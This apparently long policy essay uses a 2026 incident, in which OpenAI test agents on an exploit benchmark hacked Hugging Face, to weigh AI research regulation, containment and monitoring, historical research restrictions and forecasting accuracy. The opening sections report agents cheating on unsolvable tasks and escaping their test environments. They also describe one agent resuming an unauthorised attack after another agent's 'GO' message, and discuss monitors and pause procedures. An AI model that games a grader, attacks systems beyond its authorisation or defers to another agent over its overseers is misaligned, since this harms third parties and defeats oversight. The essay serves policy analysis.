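OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to cheating on tasks that the agents could not solve. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already used published code to work out the answer they needed, but they continued because that code suggested the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's own version of the grader did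 not check this, so the later attacks could not have improved their scores.

Some agents refused to join in. One paused because it had no authorisation to attack a real company, but resumed after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI says its agents were poor at judging whose instructions to trust.

The account of the early warnings comes mostly from OpenAI. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a separate 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's account is still unflattering. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from it that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

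### How the laws would apply

A rule that took effect on release would not have covered the model that led the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Europe's exemption for testing before release would probably have exempted it, unless a court decided that an attack on a real company counted as testing in real-world conditions. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. OpenAI would have had duties for it because it was already on sale, but the company was testing it without the safeguards in its customers' version.

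California's requirement to assess internal use fits the case better. Its incident-reporting rule fits less well, because most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The rule also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the July attack met these conditions.

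Defenders of use-based regulation can reply that ordinary law also applies before release. If a factory explodes during a test, its neighbours can sue the owner, and Hugging Face could presumably sue OpenAI for negligence. Criminal law fits less well, because hacking offences usually require that a person intended the intrusion, and nobody directed this one. The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a good reason to prevent accidents they could afford to pay for, but it does much less to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

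The attack also weakens one of Ng's reasons for thinking that such catastrophes are very unlikely. Ng cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the view that AI is already very good at avoiding accidental harm. He then roughly estimates the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century. He allows at most 0.1% for a leading system adopting such a goal, 1% for other systems failing to raise the alarm or stop it, and 1% for it gaining the means, which multiply to one in ten million. He presents the numbers as an illustration, but the second is now more doubtful. Several agents objected in July, yet OpenAI discovered the attack through a security alert. If that factor were 50%, the result would be one in 200,000. The attack provides little evidence about the other two factors, since the agents were trying to pass a test.

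### Would better containment have been enough?

OpenAI had not applied many of its usual protections to these tests. When it later added the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the company could have prevented the attack without giving up any line of research.

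However, OpenAI ran these checks itself, after the event, and had used its investigation to improve its monitors. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when agents can help one another. If it lowers the chance of a break-in from 10% to 0.1% per run, the chance of at least one break-in over 1,000 independent runs would still be about 63%, and the agent that succeeded could then share what it found with the others.

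Another alarm might not have helped either, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, responders should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This change may matter as much as the better monitors.

A cap on training compute would probably not have prevented the attack. The model that led it was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a cap that allowed one would presumably have allowed the other. OpenAI had trained the attacking model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. A ban on such training might have helped, but it would also have blocked many useful products. The attack is much better evidence for rules on how companies isolate and monitor their experiments than for limits on which experiments they run.

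OpenAI could at least shut the model down afterwards. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model, and it moved the weights into restricted storage, though it found one more version from the same family on 29 July. Nobody could shut down every copy of an open-weight model after its release. If Europe used its power to order a model's withdrawal, that would stop new downloads from the developer, but every existing copy would still work. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

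Ng argues that openness helps defenders, because people find and fix flaws faster when anybody can look for them. The July attack partly supports him, since OpenAI reported the flaws in Artifactory to its maker and helped test the fixes. But the agents had already exploited some of them. So any check that could prevent the publication of an open-weight model has to come before its release.

### Regulating the company

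Several proposals would cover work inside AI companies without telling researchers which ideas to pursue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's Carnegie Endowment paper proposes regulating the developer. Its sample law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general AI in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current year. The law would cover OpenAI's unreleased models, its sandboxes and its handling of secret algorithms.

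This would spare regulators from deciding whether a compute threshold should count failed runs, the generation of synthetic data, or the compute behind an older AI system that helped design the new one. A compute threshold can also miss capable small models. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming in 2024, but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. If dangerous capabilities triggered the law instead, a company could avoid its duties by not looking for those capabilities.

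A spending threshold could miss efficient newcomers. Winter and Bullock note that the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1 system. Its total research costs were certainly higher, but may still have been far below $1 billion. As methods improved, more developers could reach a given capability while staying under a spending threshold, just as they could with a compute threshold. A spending threshold would still cover the biggest spenders, who are usually at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave open what the covered companies would have to do, so their scheme could support anything from annual reports to strict limits on research.

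### Approval before release

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines a stricter model, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for new medicines. The agency requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed to the next stage. Its power to refuse gives companies a strong reason to test thoroughly, especially since most of their profits come from new drugs that will also need approval.

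The system works for drugs partly because a molecule is easy to identify and doctors know many of the ways it can cause harm. They can check thousands of patients for liver damage and estimate how often it occurs. An AI model can change with further training or new software around it, so the regulator must decide when it has become a new product. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that banks ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

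Even in medicine, oversight is incomplete. For drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies five years later. An AI regulator would start with far less experience and far fewer staff. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and no comparable workforce exists to examine AI developers.

Approval at release can also come too late. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without much danger, but thieves can copy a model that its developer decided not to release. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval before a large training run, or even to operate a large data centre. Approval at release could make matters worse in one respect, because it would require more tests like the one that led to the July attack. Drug law deals with this by also requiring FDA authorisation before a company tests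 a new drug on people. An equivalent for AI might require a regulator to approve the sandbox and the monitoring before a company tests a model's ability to hack.

### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock would delay most binding limits and spend heavily on preparing governments to regulate. They see a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, but are deeply uncertain how. Governments have usually been bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for instance, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. But it takes years to hire experts and set up secure ways to share information, so governments cannot wait until the danger is obvious to start preparing.

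Winter and Bullock recommend confidential reporting to government, public disclosure, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more government testing. They would also let an agency update the definition of a frontier model. A reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required roughly five companies to send one email every few months. Most of the cost of Winter and Bullock's measures would fall on taxpayers. They think even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is worth paying for, given what is at stake.

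These measures would hardly slow research, and Winter and Bullock do not want them to. They argue that restrictions in democracies might leave the work to authoritarian states. They also say an international ban on frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so people who want one should support these measures in the meantime. Toner and Fist made a similar argument for starting with a registry of large models, which could help an agency build expertise before it took on harder tasks.

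The plan's weakness is that new limits also take time. A legislature might need months to pass a law after receiving a serious warning, and Hugging Face had less than a week between the return of the message board and the end of the main attack. Winter and Bullock suggest that legislators agree in advance on rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs. Such a rule could take effect quickly, provided somebody reports the condition to the government. In May and June, the people at OpenAI who saw the warning signs did not get word of them to their own leaders.

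## Historical cases of restricted research

Governments have restricted research many times, and scientists have occasionally restricted their own. Six of the best-known cases concern nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, cryptography, embryonic stem cells, biological weapons, and experiments that can make viruses more dangerous. The cases differed greatly in how many people could do the work and in what evidence the work left behind. Some restrictions failed within weeks, while others have lasted for decades.

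### Nuclear fission

In early 1939, weeks after chemists in Berlin reported splitting uranium atoms, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish experiments that might lead to a chain reaction. Several in the United States agreed. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, and in April published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom released. German scientists wrote to their government about nuclear explosives that same month. One group's refusal defeated the plan, even though only a handful of laboratories were doing this work.

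Secrecy worked better once the war had started. From 1940 a committee of American physicists persuaded journals to hold back papers on fission. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading Western scientists had stopped publishing on the subject. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme.

The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, told most workers only what they needed for their own tasks, and anyone who revealed its secrets risked up to ten years in prison. Spies passed many of those secrets to Moscow anyway, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. A law Congress passed in 1946 made information about the design of atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, inside or outside the government, but it could not stop people from rediscovering it. In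 the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no access to secret data to design a bomb, and they produced a credible design in under three years.

Controls on material have probably done more than secrecy to limit the number of nuclear powers. Governments have started or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, and nine countries have weapons today. Inspections don't explain all of this, since some governments gave up because of cost, alliances or treaties. But anyone who wants a bomb has to obtain enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large plants and unusual equipment that inspectors can look for.

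Chips play a similar part in proposals to control AI, but the compute needed to train a model of a given capability appears to fall each year. Nuclear inspectors have for decades treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb. If that amount had fallen threefold a year, as training compute is usually estimated to do, about 100 grams would have been enough after five years.

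### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria.

The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the precautions into rules for its grant recipients in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years when the feared accidents did not happen. Genentech used bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and it went on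 sale in 1982.

The experiments needed only ordinary laboratory equipment, so nobody could have checked compliance from outside. Scientists had other reasons to comply. Few laboratories used the technique, most of them depended on the same funders and journals, and the pause requested in the letter was to end with a meeting. Soviet scientists, who had fewer ties to those funders and journals, did recombinant DNA experiments during the pause.

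Asilomar is a good precedent for a short pause while a field writes safety rules, but a weak one for a long halt. The scientists there never agreed to give up any research permanently. They also depended on one another's approval more than researchers at an AI company do, since much of the best AI work stays unpublished and its rewards come from customers and investors.

### Cryptography

Cryptography needs no special materials or facilities, and the American government found it very hard to restrict. From 1954, export law classed encryption as a munition, so sending it abroad without a licence was a crime. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a practical method the next year. An employee of the National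 Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, warned an engineering society that presenting such work at conferences might break the export law, but the researchers went ahead. The NSA later settled for a voluntary scheme in which authors could show it their papers before publication.

British government scientists had discovered the essentials of public-key cryptography by 1973 and kept them secret until 1997. The secret did not leak, but the government's lead lasted only about four years because outside researchers found the practical method independently. A secret AI method could lose its value in the same way.

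The export rules had more effect on products than on research. For years American companies had to weaken the encryption in software they sold abroad, usually to 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher tried enough of them to find the right one in eight days. Stronger software spread anyway. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and copies were soon available around the world.

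In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted calls while letting the police decrypt them with a court order. Companies, scientists and civil liberties groups opposed it, and the government abandoned it in 1996. A proposal to put compute meters inside AI chips might face similar opposition, though from far fewer buyers.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export law in court after the State Department told him that he needed to register as an arms dealer and get a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, internationally. In 1996 a federal court ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision so a larger panel could rehear the case. The government removed most of the restrictions in January 2000, and the rehearing never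 produced a ruling. Bernstein's victory therefore has less legal force than people often assume. Pressure from businesses, which had spent years asking for strong encryption to protect online payments, probably did as much as the lawsuit to change the rules.

Small AI experiments and published model weights are probably about as hard to contain as PGP was, but large training runs are not.

### Embryonic stem cells

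Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and scientists obtain them by destroying an embryo. James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. The laboratory used money from the company Geron because federal law barred public funding for research that destroyed embryos. The Clinton administration prepared to fund work on existing cells, but President Bush paused applications for that funding when he took office.

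In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that scientists could use federal money to study existing human embryonic stem cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory), but not to create or study new ones. He placed no limits on private or state money. This compromise restricted the research but also gave it its first federal support. It still caused difficulties because mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, and scientists who also worked on new lines had to keep a separate laboratory for them.

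Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much the policy reduced American research. They counted how often American and foreign scientists cited 16 important pre-policy papers on human embryonic stem cells each year. They then compared stem cells with RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching off genes. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because other countries were catching up with America in many fields. RNAi was a good match because American scientists had also pioneered it in 1998, it was just as exciting, it faced no new restriction, and laboratories could not easily switch between the two.

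The basic calculation is

relative American output = (*S*_US / *S*_foreign) / (*R*_US / *R*_foreign)

where *S* is the growth in citations to the stem cell papers since before the policy, and *R* is the same for RNAi. Suppose all four groups start at 100 citations a year. Foreign citations then rise to 300 in both fields, as do American citations to RNAi papers, while American citations to stem cell papers rise to 123. Relative American output is 1.23/3, or 0.41, which is a shortfall of 59%. American stem cell research would still have grown by 23%. The team's real model also allowed for the age of each paper, its general popularity and the calendar year.

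| Period | Estimated shortfall in American output |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |
| 2007 alone | Not statistically distinguishable from zero |

American output thus fell well behind and then largely recovered while the policy was still in force. Universities in the national top 25 had almost completely recovered soon after 2003. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Other American institutions had not fully recovered by 2007. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001. State governments contributed little to the start of the recovery, since they made their first grants for research projects in December 2005.

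Most of the estimated shortfall in 2001 must have had a cause other than the policy, because Bush announced the policy in August and a project usually takes six months to a year to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues point to uncertainty after the 2000 election. When they used other stem cell research instead of RNAi as the comparison group, only 2002 and 2003 showed a clear shortfall. They trust this comparison less because many laboratories worked on both kinds of stem cell, so the policy could have affected the comparison group as well.

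A later study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), found no significant overall effect. American scientists had contributed to 34% of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells it counted up to 2010, the same share as for RNAi and slightly more than for other stem cell research. This result can be reconciled with that of Furman and colleagues because, according to Vakili and colleagues, the field produced only 42 papers in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so a severe early shortfall would hardly change the total for the decade. Furman and colleagues measured the timing better but covered a shorter period.

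The later study also covers ten countries with stricter policies, including Germany, Italy and Japan, most of which restricted the research itself instead of one source of money. Together they produced 11% of embryonic stem cell papers, but 28% of other stem cell papers and 25% of RNAi papers over roughly the same years. Their share of embryonic stem cell papers was therefore less than half of what their share in the other fields would suggest, and it stayed low. Public opinion could partly explain this, since a country that objects strongly enough to pass a ban may also have fewer scientists who want to do the work. Even so, legal restrictions on the research appear to have had a much more lasting effect than a condition on federal grants.

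However, the research moved to other countries. Thirty-four countries with permissive rules produced 54% of the papers, and some scientists in China, India and Brazil saw American reluctance as an opportunity. Part of the American shortfall may have come from faster growth abroad, so it may be a poor measure of how much the policy slowed the field. In 2007 Thomson's team and another in Kyoto reported turning ordinary human cells into cells very similar to embryonic ones. The restrictions may have encouraged this alternative, though scientists had good medical reasons to look for it anyway.

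President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009, but it may return. The Independent's *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research* reports that NIH is now seeking comments on reducing or replacing the use of embryonic stem cells. When a restriction depends on one president's decision, the next president can lift or restore it.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It now has 189 member states but no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Its Biopreparat organisation employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites to work on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus.

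The Soviet biological weapons programme was large enough to leave traces, but foreign governments could not interpret them with confidence. A plant that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

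This case counts against the whistleblower calculation in Scher's example of a secret AI laboratory, where each employee had a 1% chance of reporting it in any year. If Biopreparat employed 30,000 people for 15 years before Pasechnik left, it had one senior defection in 450,000 person-years, compared with one report per 100 in Scher's example. But many Biopreparat employees did not know the purpose of their work, and few could travel. A small AI laboratory could not hide its purpose from its researchers so easily.

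The treaty had some value. No country now admits to having biological weapons, and the United States, which had ended its programme in 1969, did not restart it. But these weapons had limited military appeal to a country with nuclear ones, so such a country lost relatively little by giving them up. By contrast, governments expect AI to bring both military and economic advantages.

### Gain-of-function research

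Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other agent in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease, often to learn how natural outbreaks might develop. In 2011 two teams produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers paused such work in January 2012, at first for 60 days and eventually for about a year. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It replaced this pause with special reviews in December 2017.

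These measures reached only part of the field. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no overarching federal law covers laboratory safety and federal rules generally exclude privately funded research unless it involves certain listed pathogens.

An executive order of May 2025 led to a much broader policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which prohibits federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and restricts work with some foreign countries. NIH calls it the first explicit prohibition of such research. Agencies had up to 120 days to issue guidance, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November 2026 as the implementation date.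 The policy does not cover private research for now, but a working group will consider whether to extend it.

The new definition is more relevant to AI than the ban itself. Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the new policy covers any biological agent if the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain results, such as easier transmission or resistance to treatment, and could seriously harm society. A scientist therefore can't avoid the rule by choosing an unlisted virus. A rule based on AI capabilities would likewise apply to developers who chose an unusual model design.

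Someone has to predict an experiment's result before it is run. Institutions must now check all the life sciences research they conduct, including projects that nobody thought dangerous, and can lose federal funding for up to five years if they make a mistake. Borderline projects can still receive money after further review. The American Society for Microbiology objects that such broad categories will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its members have an interest in fewer restrictions, but the objection is plausible, since the same experiment can reveal how a virus might evade a vaccine and help scientists design a better one. AI researchers would find prediction even harder, because new capabilities sometimes surprise even the people who trained the model.

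### Mirror life

In each of these cases, scientists could already do at least some of the work, but nobody has yet created mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms. Thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe, and estimated that creating them was at least a decade away. Some of the scientists had previously worked towards making mirror cells.

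Part of this recommendation is now American policy. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, notes that a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in the 2026 funding ban. The ban applies to federal grants and does not bind private or foreign laboratories, so most of the restraint is still voluntary.

The conditions for restraint on creating mirror bacteria are unusually good. Few people have the necessary skills, no company sells a product that depends on the bacteria, and some leading experts want to stop. Deciding where to stop will be the difficult part, because mirror-image proteins and other molecules may make useful medicines but would also be steps towards a complete organism. AI researchers face the same problem, but hundreds of millions of people already use the intermediate products of their work. The restraint on mirror life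 is still untested, because nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Restriction and its source | Who could do the work | Physical trace | How long it held | What happened to the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Secrecy by physicists, then governments; later, controls on material | A few laboratories in 1939; later, many states | Small for theory, large for bomb material | Weeks in 1939; decades for material | Soviet bomb four years after the American one; nine nuclear states today |
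| Recombinant DNA | Voluntary pause by scientists, then NIH rules | Few laboratories | Very small | Seven months, then gradually weaker rules | Rapid growth |
| Cryptography | Export law and NSA pressure | Mathematicians with ordinary computers | Almost none | Hardly at all for research; until 2000 for many products | Continued openly |
| Embryonic stem cells | Presidential limit on federal funding | Specialised laboratories in many countries | Small | 2001–2009 | American shortfall, then recovery |
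| Biological weapons | International treaty without inspections | States with modern microbiology | Visible but ambiguous | Since 1975, with a huge Soviet violation | Secret Soviet programme into the early 1990s |
| Gain-of-function research | Federal funding pause, later a ban | Specialised laboratories | Small | 2014–2017; new ban in 2026 | Resumed under review; too early to judge the ban |

The most durable control in the table depends on a scarce material. Advanced chips are only partly comparable, because the number needed to reach a given capability keeps falling and small experiments need very few.

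Voluntary restraint worked when the community was small, its members agreed about the danger, and they had to wait only a short time. Scher provisionally puts the number of people relevant to frontier AI in the tens of thousands. They work for competing companies in rival countries and disagree about the risks, so a general agreement like Asilomar's would be much harder to reach. A brief pause among the few companies that can train frontier models would be closer to the 1974 case.

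Funding gives governments less control over AI research than over biology. A limit on federal grants affected stem cell scientists at ordinary universities, though the richest universities found other donors. The leading AI companies rely mainly on revenue and private investment, so a similar limit would hardly affect them. A ban on the research itself would bind them. Countries that legally restricted stem cell research produced less of it, which suggests that such bans can reduce domestic research. A ban on AI research would also have to cover other capable countries, or some of the work would move there.

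Demand affected how hard people tried to get around a restriction. Banks and software companies wanted strong encryption, and the government eventually relaxed its controls, whereas ordinary businesses had no use for anthrax bombs. Demand for AI is much closer to demand for encryption, because a prohibited training method might make a popular product cheaper.

Governments also need to recognise a violation. A nuclear censor could look for specific figures, such as the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, and inspectors can weigh the uranium. AI inspectors can count chips, but they have no comparable way to recognise forbidden research on methods. The Soviet biological programme is a warning about relying on a treaty that gives outsiders no way to determine whether research violates it.

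### Famous failures and forgotten projects

Six cases are too few to establish which of these features matters most. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so six cases leave at least 26 combinations untested. The features also tend to occur together. Nuclear weapons, for example, need rare materials, have few civilian buyers and frighten almost everyone, so that case alone cannot show how well material controls would work for a popular product.

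The cases are also famous, which makes them a poor sample. People remember weapons that governments built and treaties that they broke, but are less likely to have heard of projects that were abandoned. Nobody built the ten-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller proposed, which would have been some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Engineers gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft, and Soviet officials cancelled an early national computer network. Many other projects may have ended without leaving a public record. If so, the best-known cases make restraint look rarer than it is.

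But governments can abandon projects for reasons other than restraint. Nuclear aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and bureaucratic rivalry helped kill the Soviet network. If a government stops because a technology looks useless, its decision is weak evidence that it would give up something as valuable as AI. Historians often cannot separate these motives, particularly when officials had reasons to present a budget cut as a matter of principle, or a principled decision as a budget cut.

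Advocates of a halt can find more examples by counting ordinary regulation. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone, mentions nuclear power, medicines, housing and hairdressing. These examples show that governments can make an industry slower and more expensive. But most concern what people may build, sell or do for customers, so they are better evidence for deployment regulation than for research-level control. Uranium enrichment is a stronger example, and it again depends on a scarce material.

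Secrecy can also bias the record in the opposite direction, because an undiscovered violation makes a restriction look successful. In 1988, a historian relying on public evidence might well have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, even though thousands of people at Biopreparat were still working on weapons.

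## How well the direction of research has been predicted

The American gain-of-function policy of 2026 requires institutions to judge in advance what an experiment could produce, and a body that licensed AI research would have to do the same. Inspectors could use Scher's proposed register of research plans to see what a laboratory intended to try, but someone would still have to judge what it was likely to find.

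The technology policy researcher David Collingridge explained the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow, difficult and expensive. Other writers call this Collingridge's dilemma. In one of his examples, a British Royal Commission in the early twentieth century thought the most serious problem with the motor car was the dust from untarred roads. Regulating research means acting while change is still easy, so the main problem is lack of information.

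Collingridge wanted societies to develop technology in small steps, keep it flexible, and learn quickly from mistakes while they were still minor. He did not conclude that governments should stop uncertain research. His approach suits most software, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, and some mistakes with very capable systems might not be minor.

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, in which a society delays dangerous technologies and speeds up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. This takes less foresight than predicting dates, since a broad vaccine is useful whether an engineered virus appears in five years or fifteen, but somebody still has to know which technologies are protective. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a way to train AI systems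 on people's judgments of their behaviour, so that the systems would pursue the goals people really have. A regulator at the time would have had good reason to classify this as safety research. The same method later helped to turn language models into ChatGPT, a product that companies raced to match.

### Scored forecasts of technology

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel rate them all. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, the eight judges used a scale from 1, for a remarkable prediction that came true, to 5, for a baffling one. About 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.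 The best forecasts included business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected 90 to 95% to come true, so they were far too confident.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter rule on a larger sample. A forecast was correct only if it missed the date of the event by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

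*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports much better results. Kott and Perconti took 81 forecasts for 2020 from books and reports of the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists whether each technology existed. A technology counted if there was a working system anywhere in the world, even an experimental one, and the scientists could give partial credit.

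| Forecasts | Number | Rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list, scored by Albright | 100 | Average rating of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years ahead | About 300, with the row below | Within 30% of the time horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues, 11 years or more ahead | | Within 30% of the time horizon | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti, 20–30 years ahead | 81 | System exists by 2020, partial credit allowed | 76% |

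Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the different scoring rules. If a technology arrived ten years earlier than forecast, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, and Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure. Kott and Perconti also left out vague forecasts and, as they acknowledge, technologies that nobody had predicted. The second omission matters a great deal to a regulator, who has to worry about methods that nobody on the panel thought of.

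Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 more forecasts, on subjects such as population and energy as well as technology. Forecasts from trends were more accurate than expert opinion, and events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later. Every method beat uninformed guessing, but Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, does not find that comparison convincing. He explains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that old forecasts are often too vague to score, rarely include a confidence level, and come with no simple alternative to compare them against, so a forecaster can score well just by predicting easy things.

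Albright, Kott and Perconti, and Fye and colleagues all found that forecasts about computing were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications as correct, against less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti's figures were 87% for information technologies and 65% for physical ones. Albright attributes the difference to the steady trends in cost and capability that computing was already following by 1967. This is encouraging for forecasting AI, at least as long as the trends continue.

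The consequences of a technology are harder to predict. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about effects did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself, and specific expertise made no difference to accuracy. A licensing body would need to predict effects, and would presumably rely on people with specific expertise.

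### Forecasts of AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which had usable dates. More than a third of those 95 put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to earlier predictions that had already failed.

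Larger surveys have produced unstable answers too. The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date by which they saw a 50% chance of this moved only from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, then to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey also asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, which should happen at about the same time, and their answer was 2116.

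These dates are still in the future, but some shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave this a chance of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One surprise proves little, but in 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

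The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake with *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of very fast progress towards superintelligence. When the project graded the scenario's forecasts for 2025, it found that the measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative forecasts were on track. At that pace, a development forecast to take two years would take about three. The project was grading its own work, and the early part of the scenario was the easiest to get right. Even so, an error of one year in three is small compared with the 69-year gap between the two answers in the 2023 survey.

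### Training error and particular abilities

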